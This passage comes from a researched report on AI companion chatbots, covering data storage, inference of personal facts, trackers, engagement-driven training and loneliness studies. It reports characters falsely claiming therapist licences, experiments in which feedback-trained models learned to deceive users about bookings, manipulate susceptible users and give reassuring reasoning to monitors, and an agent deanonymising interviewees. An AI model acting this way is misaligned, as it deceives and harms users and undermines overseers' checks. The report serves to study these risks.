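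The tests also don't prove that either company wanted its characters to lie. On both services, users create characters by writing a short description, and the model supplies the rest. The federation created a therapist character and described it as unlicensed, but the character still claimed to have a licence in North Carolina and gave a number. The model is probably imitating how therapists talk, and they usually promise confidentiality.

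That explanation makes a deliberate plan less likely, but it does not excuse leaving the fault in place. ChatGPT did not claim to have a licence or offer confidentiality when the federation tested it, so an operator can apparently prevent such claims. Character.AI already restricted some other kinds of character. Seven months after the complaint, the federation was still reporting false promises on Character.AI.

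### How users weigh comfort against distrust

Many of the companion users whom Chiu and Foote interviewed trusted their companion but doubted the company that ran it. "It's mostly the company behind it that gives me more privacy concerns," one said. Another had studied the privacy rules before starting, while others trusted the company's intentions or had decided their data was not important enough to worry about.

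As a precaution, many users withheld their full names, photographs or social security numbers, and some used false names or separate email addresses. One was happy to share any text because it could not "really be traced back to me", but would not send a picture of a face.

Such precautions protect people's identities better than the details of their lives. The privacy analyst Sydney Saubestre told Smalley that months of detailed conversation can identify someone even after a company has removed their name. Participants had agreed to let Zhan and colleagues publish anonymised conversations, but the researchers decided against it because details such as the dates of someone's career moves could still identify them.

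The character's personality also affects how careful people are. One interviewee shared less with ChatGPT than with a companion, because the companion seemed to have an identity and ChatGPT was more like a "very intelligent box". Several people worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it keeping too many. They saw the shared history as the basis of the relationship, and some accepted their chats being used for training because it might improve their companion. An operator that keeps everything therefore gives these users something they want, even if it also has its own reasons for doing so.

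People who discuss the subject online sound more worried. In *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) analysed 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit forums, written between November 2024 and November 2025. They searched for terms such as "privacy" and "delete data", so their collection overrepresents people with a complaint. It cannot measure how common the concerns are, but it is better evidence of what prompts them.

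Some users objected as soon as an app asked for an identity document, a selfie or access to their email. "A companion doesn't need access to everything in my email account," one wrote. Like the web form in the trial, these requests made the data collection obvious and seemed out of proportion to a chat with a fictional character.

Other concerns arose only after people had confided. Azam and colleagues found that users came to regard their chats as something like a diary, and resented uses of them that they might have accepted for ordinary app data. After a policy change, one user cancelled a paid plan and deleted the account because the company might train its models on their role-play, protesting "that's MY story". Another found that a companion had saved notes about a traumatic experience and social anxiety, asked it to stop saving memories, and then permanently deleted the account.

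Users also struggled to work out what the companies were doing. One could not reconcile a privacy symbol in the app with the explanation in the privacy notice. Another was alarmed when a chatbot guessed that they lived in Germany. A chatbot can make such a guess without secret tracking, but users can't easily check whether they were tracked.

One user cleared and archived a chat and turned off its messages, but still got notifications in which the character tried to start talking again. Most of Chiu and Foote's interviewees felt in control of what they typed, but much less in control of what happened to it afterwards. One assumed that the company would keep a copy of any chat that a user deleted.

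## What a company can learn from stored conversations and do with them

### What operators store

A companion operator's records go well beyond the chat itself. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Governance of Intimacy*, read the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic companion services. Three are Western: Replika, Nomi and Ani, a character in xAI's Grok. The others are Chinese: Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye, the Chinese version of Talkie. Two researchers coded every document independently, and their colleagues helped settle doubtful cases. Between them, the documents mention:

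- messages, voice recordings, photos and uploaded files, along with the character's replies
- names, email addresses, dates of birth, subscriptions and purchases
- clicks, features used and the length of each session
- IP addresses, device identifiers and approximate location
- preferences, including ones the company has inferred
- information from linked social media accounts and public sources

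All six companies list account details, communications and technical data, but the rest varies. Replika and Maoxiang also mention data on face or head movements. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maoxiang's policy even covers other apps running on the user's device. Nomi's 2023 policy is much vaguer, referring to information that users "directly provide to us" or generate by using the service.

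A company can learn a lot from usage records, even without the messages. If someone opens a companion app at four every morning, the company can guess that they work nights or sleep badly.

Most of the six companies keep data for as long as they consider necessary or the law requires. Nomi promises that deleted data is gone at once and "cannot be recovered", but users have no practical way to check this.

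### Turning one message into a profile

An operator can have a language model turn chats into a list of facts about the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for this, which instructs the model to list as many lasting facts as possible, encourages guessing, and requires a confidence score for each fact. Facts the user stated score at least 0.9, clearly implied ones 0.6 to 0.89, weakly implied ones 0.3 to 0.59, and speculation below 0.3.

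Suppose Maya's operator applied this prompt to an invented message:

> Just got in. Nights again, and the ward was two short. Anna finally texted, but only to say Mum's care home has put its fees up and I owe a third. Can't pay it till payday. At least I'm sleeping now I'm back on the sertraline. Leo's with his dad till Sunday, so it's just you and me.

The resulting profile might look like this, with made-up scores:

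| Fact about the user | Stated or inferred | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Works nights | Stated | 0.95 |
| Has a mother in a care home | Stated | 0.95 |
| Takes sertraline, an antidepressant | Stated | 0.95 |
| Works in a hospital, perhaps as a nurse | Inferred from "the ward" | 0.8 |
| Has had depression or anxiety more than once | Inferred from "back on the sertraline" | 0.7 |
| Is a mother who has separated from her child's father | Inferred from "Leo's with his dad" | 0.7 |
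| Has few savings | Inferred from "Can't pay it till payday" | 0.65 |
| Is between 35 and 55 | Inferred from having a young child and an elderly mother | 0.4 |
| Lives in Britain | Inferred from "Mum" and "the ward" | 0.4 |
| Would pay for company when lonely | Inferred from "just you and me" | 0.2 |

The user stated only three of these ten facts, and some of the others could be wrong. If Leo is a dog that a couple shares after a break-up, the user could just as well be a man without children. But the operator has months of other messages, and a single mention of Leo's school would show that Leo is a child.

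The message also contains information about Anna, her mother and Leo's father, who may never have used the app. Of the six platforms that Ma and colleagues compare in a table, only Maoxiang mentions other people's privacy in its policy.

### How accurate the inferences are

Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer facts such as a person's location, occupation and income from their online writing. Researchers have since applied this kind of inference to chatbot conversations.

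*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) adapted Staab's method to 240 artificial conversations, each based on a different profile from a US health survey. One model played the person in the profile, with instructions to speak briefly and keep personal information private. A second model, which had not seen the profile, played a supportive chatbot. The researchers then gave a model the finished conversation and asked it for 21 facts about the person, with up to three guesses for each.

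On average, the model found evidence for nine of the 21 facts, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. That is about seven correct facts from a conversation in which the user typically wrote a dozen messages. When it guessed, it was right about mental health conditions 95% of the time, marital status 94%, age 87% and occupation 65%. It guessed income in only eight conversations and was right in three. These results do not separate facts the simulated person stated from facts the model inferred.

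The conversations exposed about as many of the 21 facts as real counselling transcripts did, but the simulated people revealed how depressed they were far more often than real clients did, and their age and sex less often. Wang and colleagues conclude that their results probably overstate how much conversations expose about mental health and understate how much they expose about demographics.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had agreed to donate. Across all the histories the researchers collected, about a third of messages contained personal information, most often about work or education. People rarely stated their age or gender outright.

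The researchers removed every message in which a model detected an explicit statement about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They scored it on a scale that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, where 1 is perfect:

| Fact | Model's score | Score from always guessing the commonest answer |
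|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The first 5% of a conversation history was usually enough for a correct guess of country or gender that did not change later. The country score may be somewhat too high, because the filter did not target local place names or currencies, and writing in Portuguese was a strong sign that a user was from Brazil.

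The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model tended to treat technical questions as a sign of a young Western man. It identified only half of the women as women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being that old. It also placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain. Companion chats probably contain less about software and more about family, which could make gender and age easier to infer. Newer models may also do better than Llama 3.3.

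Personality seems harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three models judge speakers' personalities from 555 interviews, compared the results with the speakers' own questionnaire answers, and found the models' ability limited. Claims that a company can infer a user's personality from chats therefore have weaker support than claims that it can learn about their family, work or health.

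Wrong inferences can also harm users. If an operator wrongly records that someone has depression, that person may get replies, offers or safety measures meant for people who do, and may never find out why.

### Why removing names does not make chats anonymous

Companies often say that they remove identifying details before reusing data. Ma and colleagues found that some romantic companion platforms claim the right to keep using "de-identified" data even after a user has deleted all personal data. How much this protects people depends on whether anyone can still identify a chat's writer after those details are removed.

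A combination of ordinary details can identify someone even if none does so alone. Sweeney calculated in 2000 that postcode, birth date and gender singled out 87% of the US population. Many people work nights on a hospital ward, but far fewer also have a mother in a care home, share custody of a son and quarrelled with a sister in March. Users reveal more such details with each month of conversation.

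Until recently, finding the person behind a text took a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave the task to an AI agent that could search the web, which cost $1 to $4 per profile in their main tests. They also tried the agent on interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The researchers judged that it correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and it appeared to name the wrong person for two others.

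Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews in the larger collection, including those with people in other occupations. They verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true share could be higher, because nobody has published a list of participants to check against.

To measure accuracy, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best AI systems named the right person in just under half. The researchers then masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews that the systems could identify, and at least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them. This sample included only people who were already identifiable, so the result does not mean that 85% of companion users could be found.

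Most companion users are probably harder to find by web search than published scientists or people with their own websites. But someone who already knows the user doesn't need to search. Anna would recognise the message about the care home even without her name in it. The operator usually has the user's email address too, so its copy of the chats is anonymous only if it has separated them from the account.

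### Memory, training and human review

Users notice memory more than any other use of their stored conversations, and at least one operator charges them to see what it has saved. In Paradot, one of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, a researcher read that the app was creating memories, clicked to see them and got an offer to upgrade instead.

All six companies that Zhan, Xu and colleagues studied may also use what users write to train or improve their systems, and only three offer a way to refuse. Grok has a setting for it, Zhumengdao asks users to contact the company, and Maoxiang offers both. Nomi trains only on anonymised data, according to Ma and colleagues, but long personal chats are difficult to anonymise reliably.

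A user who withdraws permission to train on their conversations does not undo the training already done. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, explains that a company cannot reliably remove particular information from a trained model without costly retraining. A model the company still uses may therefore retain traces of what someone confided, even after that person deletes their account.

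Employees may read chats too. The three Western companies in the analysis by Zhan, Xu and colleagues all reserve access for authorised staff, and Grok's policy lists improving features and investigating misuse as reasons. Maoxiang may send content to outside reviewers. Some of this is justified, for example to investigate threats or find out why a character responded badly to someone in distress. But a user who has told Maya about the sertraline may not expect a person to read the message. In one of the Reddit posts that Azam and colleagues collected, a user asked companies to explain what developers and support staff can see.

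### Service providers and new owners

An operator that rents its model from another company has to send that company its users' messages, which creates more copies of them. *What's on Your Mind?* reports that the journaling app Rosebud uses three AI providers, so a user's entries could exist on four systems. Nine of the mental health apps in that study mention AI providers without naming them, so users can't ask those providers to delete anything. Companion apps built on rented models can create the same problem.

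A sale can also give another company the records, as Character.AI's pending sale would. Nomi's terms allow it to use content in the "financing, sale, [or] transfer" of the service. The privacy analyst Sydney Saubestre told Smalley that Character.AI's old privacy policy would bind its buyer, but that the buyer could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in exchange for an incentive.

### Permission to use data for "any purpose"

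Some companies reserve much broader rights than any of these uses would require. Rauh and colleagues read the terms and privacy policies of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, and found that those of Linky and Nomi let the companies use data for "any purpose". HiWaifu's were unclear about whether it shared messages with third parties, and the apps' documents did not make clear whether conversations could be used for training.

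Zhan, Xu and colleagues found that Grok's terms of service let the company share user content for "any purpose", even though its privacy policy sets narrower limits. Replika claims a "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable" licence to what users write. Users keep the copyright, but it gives them little control over how the company uses the text.

A company may not do everything that a broadly worded licence permits. Lawyers often draft licences broadly so that a company can store, copy and display content without asking each time. The two studies were based on documents and do not show what happened on the companies' servers. But wording this broad leaves users with no limit to rely on, and a future owner or managers short of money could use the permission more aggressively than the people who wrote it.

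People usually accept the terms when they sign up, before they have become attached to a character or told it anything important. Zhan, Xu and colleagues point out that the consent stays the same while the disclosures become more intimate. Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky could also change their terms immediately and without notice, according to Rauh and colleagues.

### Trackers on chatbot websites

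Information can also reach other companies through trackers, pieces of outside code that websites include to count visitors or measure advertising. In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested the websites of 42 chatbots for *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They created accounts, sent the same kinds of message to each chatbot, moved between conversations, and recorded everything the browser sent out.

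Twenty-one of the sites sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' messages word for word. Many also sent the user's email address, which can connect a chat to a real person.

Bekos and colleagues think much of this is unintended. A tracker on a shop's website typically reads the title of each page, such as "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbot sites treat each conversation as a page and generate its title from the user's first message, so the same tracker collects a summary of a private conversation. Some trackers also record the visible text of a page so that the site's owner can replay a visit.

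The results for companion services were mixed:

- On Character.AI, Meta received the conversation title and Google received the email address.
- On PolyBuzz, Google received both, though in separate requests with no shared identifier.
- On iAsk's companion mode, which offers emotional support, Google received the title, the user's messages and the email address.

On Character.AI and PolyBuzz, the title was only the character's name, and the researchers found no tracker collecting the messages. Even a name can reveal something about the user, for instance if the character is a therapist or clearly sexual.

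The researchers tested only websites, from one location in the United States, and accepted all cookies. Companion users mostly use phone apps, which may contain different trackers. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made an often-quoted count of trackers in romantic chatbot apps, but it dates from early 2024 and doesn't show what those apps contain now.

Operators can fix such problems once they know about them. The operators of ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had been collecting conversation details before Bekos and colleagues had finished their work, and the operator of a legal chatbot changed its settings after they reported the leak. Users can sometimes protect themselves too, by using private chat sessions. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found third-party code on 17 of 20 popular chatbots, but no conversation content or user identities reached third parties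 in any private chat session it tested.

### Leaks

Any stored conversation can also leak. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that offers many AI models in one place but is not a companion app, had left a store of files open on the internet. The store held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Some of the files were customer support logs about sex dolls.

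The breach happened because the company had left a database unprotected, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. Nobody has confirmed that criminals found the files before the researchers did. When a companion chatbot's operator reaches its models through an intermediary, the safety of users' conversations depends on the intermediary's security as well as the operator's.

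Companion chatbot companies promise very different levels of data protection. Replika's policy describes encryption, firewalls and limits on which staff can see data, while Nomi's terms warn that transmissions "may be unencrypted". Neither statement proves how secure the data is in practice.

### The operators' case for keeping conversations

Operators have a good argument for storing a great deal, because few people would want a companion that forgot everything overnight and had to ask who Anna was every evening. Inference can also help users. If Maya's software infers that the user sleeps during the day, it can stop sending cheerful messages at noon. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both central to personalisation and a privacy risk.

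The case for training on stored conversations is similar. An operator can see from real conversations where its characters contradict themselves, miss a joke or respond badly to distress, and artificial test chats may not reveal the same faults. Correcting these faults benefits users, including those who pay nothing.

These arguments don't justify everything the policies allow. To remember Anna, the operator needs notes that it uses for this one user and deletes on request. It does not need a perpetual licence, an unlimited choice of purposes or a tracker that sends the conversation's title to Meta. Wanting to be remembered is also not the same as agreeing to let staff, contractors or a future owner read the same notes.

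A company can train on chats to improve its product without including every user by default. Until September 2025, Anthropic's policy was to train on conversations with its assistant Claude only if the user had opted in, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). Asking first would probably leave a companion operator with fewer and less varied conversations, which would hurt a small company more than a large one. But the users who declined would mostly be those who object to the training, and their chats may well be the most intimate.

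## How companions are trained and designed to keep people talking

MiniMax's accounts only link engagement to income, but Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, has described how it increases engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how the company used its users' behaviour to pick replies that lengthen conversations and bring people back. Chai has since moved on to stronger techniques, but the 2023 method is a simple example of the principle.

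### From users' behaviour to a chosen reply

Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland.

To get examples of good and bad replies, developers often pay people to rank them. This is slow and expensive, so Chai labeled replies by what users did next. In the simplest version, a reply got a 1, for engaging, if the user sent another message, and a 0 if the conversation ended there. The researchers later required two more messages for a 1, which worked better. They also tried labels based on star ratings and on the retry button, which users press to get a different reply.

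Such labels cost almost nothing to collect, but they don't show why a user left. If Maya suggests ringing Anna and the user closes the app to do it, the suggestion gets a 0, just as a boring reply would.

Next, the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. It reads a possible reply, r, together with the recent conversation, and estimates the probability that the user will carry on:

R(r) = P(user continues | r, conversation so far)

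The training examples came from 50 million partial conversations on the app. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Chai also publicly released the conversations, which it described as anonymised.

In the last step, the chatbot writes several candidate replies to each message, and the software sends the one with the highest score. If S is the set of N candidates, then:

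reply sent = argmax R(r), for r in S

"Argmax" means the candidate with the highest score, and engineers call the technique best-of-N sampling. Chai normally used four candidates. Using sixteen made conversations about 14% longer than using four, but every extra candidate takes more computing time.

Suppose a user tells the chatbot Maya, "Bad day. My sister still won't talk to me," and Maya generates four candidate replies. The scores in this example are invented.

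| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry. Is there a friend you could see tonight?" | 0.52 |
| "That's rough. These things usually blow over." | 0.47 |
| "What did she say the last time you spoke?" | 0.74 |
| "You deserve better. I'd never shut you out. What did she do this time?" | 0.81 |

The software sends the reply that scored 0.81. The reward model has learned from earlier chats only that people tend to answer messages like this one. Nobody told Maya to criticise Anna or to present herself as the more loyal of the two. A real reward model might well score the neutral question about the last conversation higher, and that question would do no harm. But the formula does not reward being fair to Anna or sending the user to a friend.

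### What Chai's live tests found

Chai judged the method partly by mean conversation length, or MCL, which is the average number of messages a user sends in a session. For m sessions containing n₁, n₂ and so on up to nₘ messages:

MCL = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) ÷ m

Three sessions of 5, 10 and 30 messages have a mean length of 15. If the longest doubles to 60, the mean rises to 25, even though the other two are unchanged. An operator can therefore raise the mean session length a lot by getting a minority of users to talk for much longer.

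The researchers randomly assigned real users to the ordinary chatbot or to one with a reward model. The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but in the detailed results the largest gain from a reward model alone is 51%, and a reward model combined with a better chatbot achieved 54%. The paper also has blanks where some figures belong, which is another reason for some caution about its numbers.

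To measure retention, Chai gave each version at least 10,000 new users and followed them for 30 days. With the most successful reward model, retention on day 30 was 30% higher than without one. If 10 users in 100 would otherwise have been active that day, for example, 13 were. The results depended on what the reward model had learned to predict:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
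|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting only whether the user would keep talking did the most to lengthen conversations but the least to improve retention. Predicting whether the user would reject a reply had twice that effect on retention, though it hardly lengthened conversations. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% may be chance. Still, people seem to return more because they like the replies than because conversations last longer. This gives some support to the companies' claim that engagement reflects quality.

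### Chai's training since 2023

According to a timeline on Chai's website, in May 2023 the company began to train the chatbot itself with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it writes high-scoring replies more often. The aim was to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". In June, Chai introduced a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals from users, and by December its software was choosing among eight candidate replies.

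Chai later adopted newer training methods and credits two of them with raising engagement by 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. When it started work on much larger models in November 2025, it said the goal was "increasing user revenue and screentime". It reports that both rose by 25% after it deployed such models that December.

Chai doesn't explain in the timeline how it measured these gains, and a company that wants investors and recruits has reason to exaggerate them. Its stated goals are more reliable evidence than its percentages. Chai has written that it trains models to keep sessions going and to increase screen time. Other companion operators may train their models differently.

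Chai presents the same work as an improvement in quality. Its *Applied Research* page, written for prospective staff and partners, attributes growth in "monetization and engagement" entirely to better AI. WFMJ's promotional article *CHAI AI the research lab has now trained a social LLM* cites Sensor Tower figures showing that Chai's users spend almost three times as long in the app as ChatGPT's users spend in ChatGPT.

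In the press release *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, describes a safety system meant to delight customers and protect their "long-term wellbeing". Staff try to break the safeguards and then strengthen them. The release, published in July 2026 while Apple was reviewing the app, reports annual revenue of over $100 million. It gives no measure of well-being to compare with the figures for screen time, so outsiders can't tell which Chai would put first if the two conflicted.

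### How feedback can teach a model to manipulate

A company can set an engagement target without wanting to manipulate anyone. Training rewards any reply that raises engagement, whether by being funny or by making the user feel guilty, and the developers may never find out which. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training of this kind can lead a model to manipulate users.

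Researchers took Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and approved if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another setting, a booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings if they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them it had booked their tickets.

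Most real users would not reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users were easy to sway. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. A companion's saved notes about a user would contain many similar cues. An operator that read a random sample of chats could easily miss the problem.

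Williams and colleagues tried to stop the harmful advice by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and started talking users out of their trips.

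The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a company that read it to check for harmful behavior could be falsely reassured.

These experiments used simulated users, small models and exchanges of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues ruled out live trials because of the cost and ethical problems, but they cite another team's study in which models trained on human approval learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were correct.

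The experiments also went further than Chai's 2023 method because they used training to change what the chatbot wrote. Best-of-N sampling, which Chai used in 2023, can only choose among replies the chatbot would have written anyway. Chai's later methods are closer to the experiments in this respect, but it is unknown whether they have taught its characters to manipulate anyone. The 2023 tests did track conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, so a manipulative reply that kept someone talking would have counted as a success.

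### Dark patterns in five companion apps

Operators can also use the app around the conversation to keep people coming back. Rauh and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin listed more than 130 companion apps and picked the five with the most users among those that focus on relationships and let people customise characters. One researcher followed the same script in each app. Two researchers then reviewed the recordings separately, marked every dark pattern they saw and compared notes.

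Most of the patterns fall into two groups. Information-flow patterns give users false, unclear, missing or late information, such as a claim that a character has "infinite" memory. Choice-architecture patterns steer or restrict users' choices, for example with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X.

| App | Information-flow patterns | Choice-architecture patterns |
|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 |
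| Linky | 14 | 20 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 |
| Total | 87 | 100 |

The researchers disagreed about only 12 of these 187 cases. They noted another 89 possible dark patterns that did not fit either group, and disagreed about 11 of them. Some of those disputes were about features that many apps have, such as rewards for inviting friends, and about where ordinary marketing ends.

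The totals are a poor way to rank the apps. Researchers have more to count in an app with more screens, and a vague price description counts as much as a feature that interrupts users all day. Linky has the second-lowest total, yet it sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. To turn them off, users had to find at least four settings on two screens.

Many of the patterns involved money. All five apps use a virtual currency, which hides how much people are spending and can leave them with "loose change" that is worth nothing elsewhere. Replika, Linky and Paradot give some away each day to users who open the app. Linky puts this reward on the subscription screen, so people see the paid plans whenever they collect it. Linky and Paradot also give users virtual currency for switching on notifications. Linky also has slot-machine games and paid random draws.

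Replika, Linky and Paradot also assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Rauh and colleagues argue that this undermines the claim that companions let people practise realistic social interaction, because friends don't award each other points in real life.

Mobile games have used daily rewards and levels for years, and a companion app can add a character who seems to care whether the user takes part. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screen and has it react happily when the user buys it something. Some characters expressed worry when researchers had been away, and most objected when a researcher announced plans to cancel and delete the app.

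The audit records what a new user with an Android phone would have seen in November 2025, and apps change quickly. The researchers didn't use the apps long enough to learn how the characters behave after months, and they didn't measure whether any feature made people spend more time or money. They found Google Play reviews with similar complaints, including from people who had paid and not received what they expected. But they searched for reviews that matched their findings, so the reviews can't show how common the complaints are.

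### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

The companies' best defence of long use is that people enjoy it. Chai's users gave the top mark to 84% of the messages they rated. If companions also make people less lonely, long conversations could be a sign that the product works.

The Harvard research that Claypool mentions, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), supports this more directly than any satisfaction score. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and those who did nothing felt lonelier afterwards.

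The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 participants, mostly over a question about the survey that many seem to have misunderstood. The results showed the same pattern with those people included. The main analysis had only 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human group, too few to establish that a chatbot is as good as a person, even for 15 minutes.

In the team's week-long experiment, daily chats kept relieving loneliness, but the benefit did not build up from one session to the next, as De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, acknowledges. This review of the research, which includes several of De Freitas's own studies, also describes longer trials by various teams:

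- In a six-week trial with college students, a companion designed for wellness improved well-being compared with no app.
- In a 21-day trial with 183 people, daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.
- In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion. The people had briefly met beforehand, which may have helped.

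A companion does well when it replaces an empty evening or a video, but less well when it replaces regular contact with another person. The word-game result is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, though the trial does not rule out that some users become dependent.

A few users may benefit far more than an average suggests. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A survey can't verify this, but if even some of them are right, the app helped those students a great deal.

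### Attachment without lasting benefit

Someone can feel less lonely after a chat and still be growing dependent on the chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 UK adults for four weeks to find out whether they were becoming dependent. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

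The researchers controlled the model's warmth by adjusting its internal activity instead of giving it written instructions. This let them vary the warmth in small, even steps.

People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions better. Developers often train models on ratings from single conversations, when warmth appeals most. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. These results are some evidence from real people that immediate approval is a poor guide to what serves the user, a problem that Williams and colleagues could only simulate.

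People with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with the cold versions, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They also felt less and less understood, but became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI. Those who did reported much more sadness than those who didn't. Politeness explains part of the goodbyes, but people who had talked to the AI for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as a comparison group who had talked to it once.

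Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that it had risen steadily. The typical 2025 model was not far below the level that produced the most attachment.

After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general well-being. They improved people's mood just after a chat, which fits the short-lived relief in the Harvard experiments, but this effect weakened over time. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

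The trial also measured how comfortable people felt sharing personal information. Participants in every group were fairly comfortable, averaging 68 points out of 100, and warmth raised this by about 2.5 points. The topic of conversation had a larger effect. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters were 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week they were 9 points more comfortable. This supports interviews in which companion users said they shared more over time, although the trial did not measure how much people revealed. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats had surprisingly little effect on most outcomes, even though people noticed it.

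Participants spent far less time talking with AI than many companion users do. Their 21 sessions totaled at most three and a half hours, and the average Character.AI user spends that long in the app in less than two days. Participants were also members of the general public using a research model. People who seek out a companion might get more from it or become attached faster.

Surveys of Replika users suggest that people can become strongly attached to commercial companions. According to De Freitas, users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except family members. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. Such surveys reach people who have kept using the app, so they provide little evidence about those who lost interest.

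Evidence about long-term harm is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. But it had no group that went without AI, as De Freitas points out, so it can't show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, but that link alone doesn't establish the cause.

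*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes companions as highly useful for isolated people but warns that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. These are often the same people, so it is hard to tell whom a companion helps.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar split when they followed individuals. Over the month, 45% of participants came to like the AI more and also grew sadder when conversations ended, as people might with any friend. Another 23% grew sadder at these endings but liked the AI less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more shows this second pattern. If those people also discuss personal matters instead of politics, the estimate is one more for every 11. An operator that tracks only conversation length and retention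 could not tell the two groups apart, because people in both may keep coming back.

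## What companions say when users try to leave

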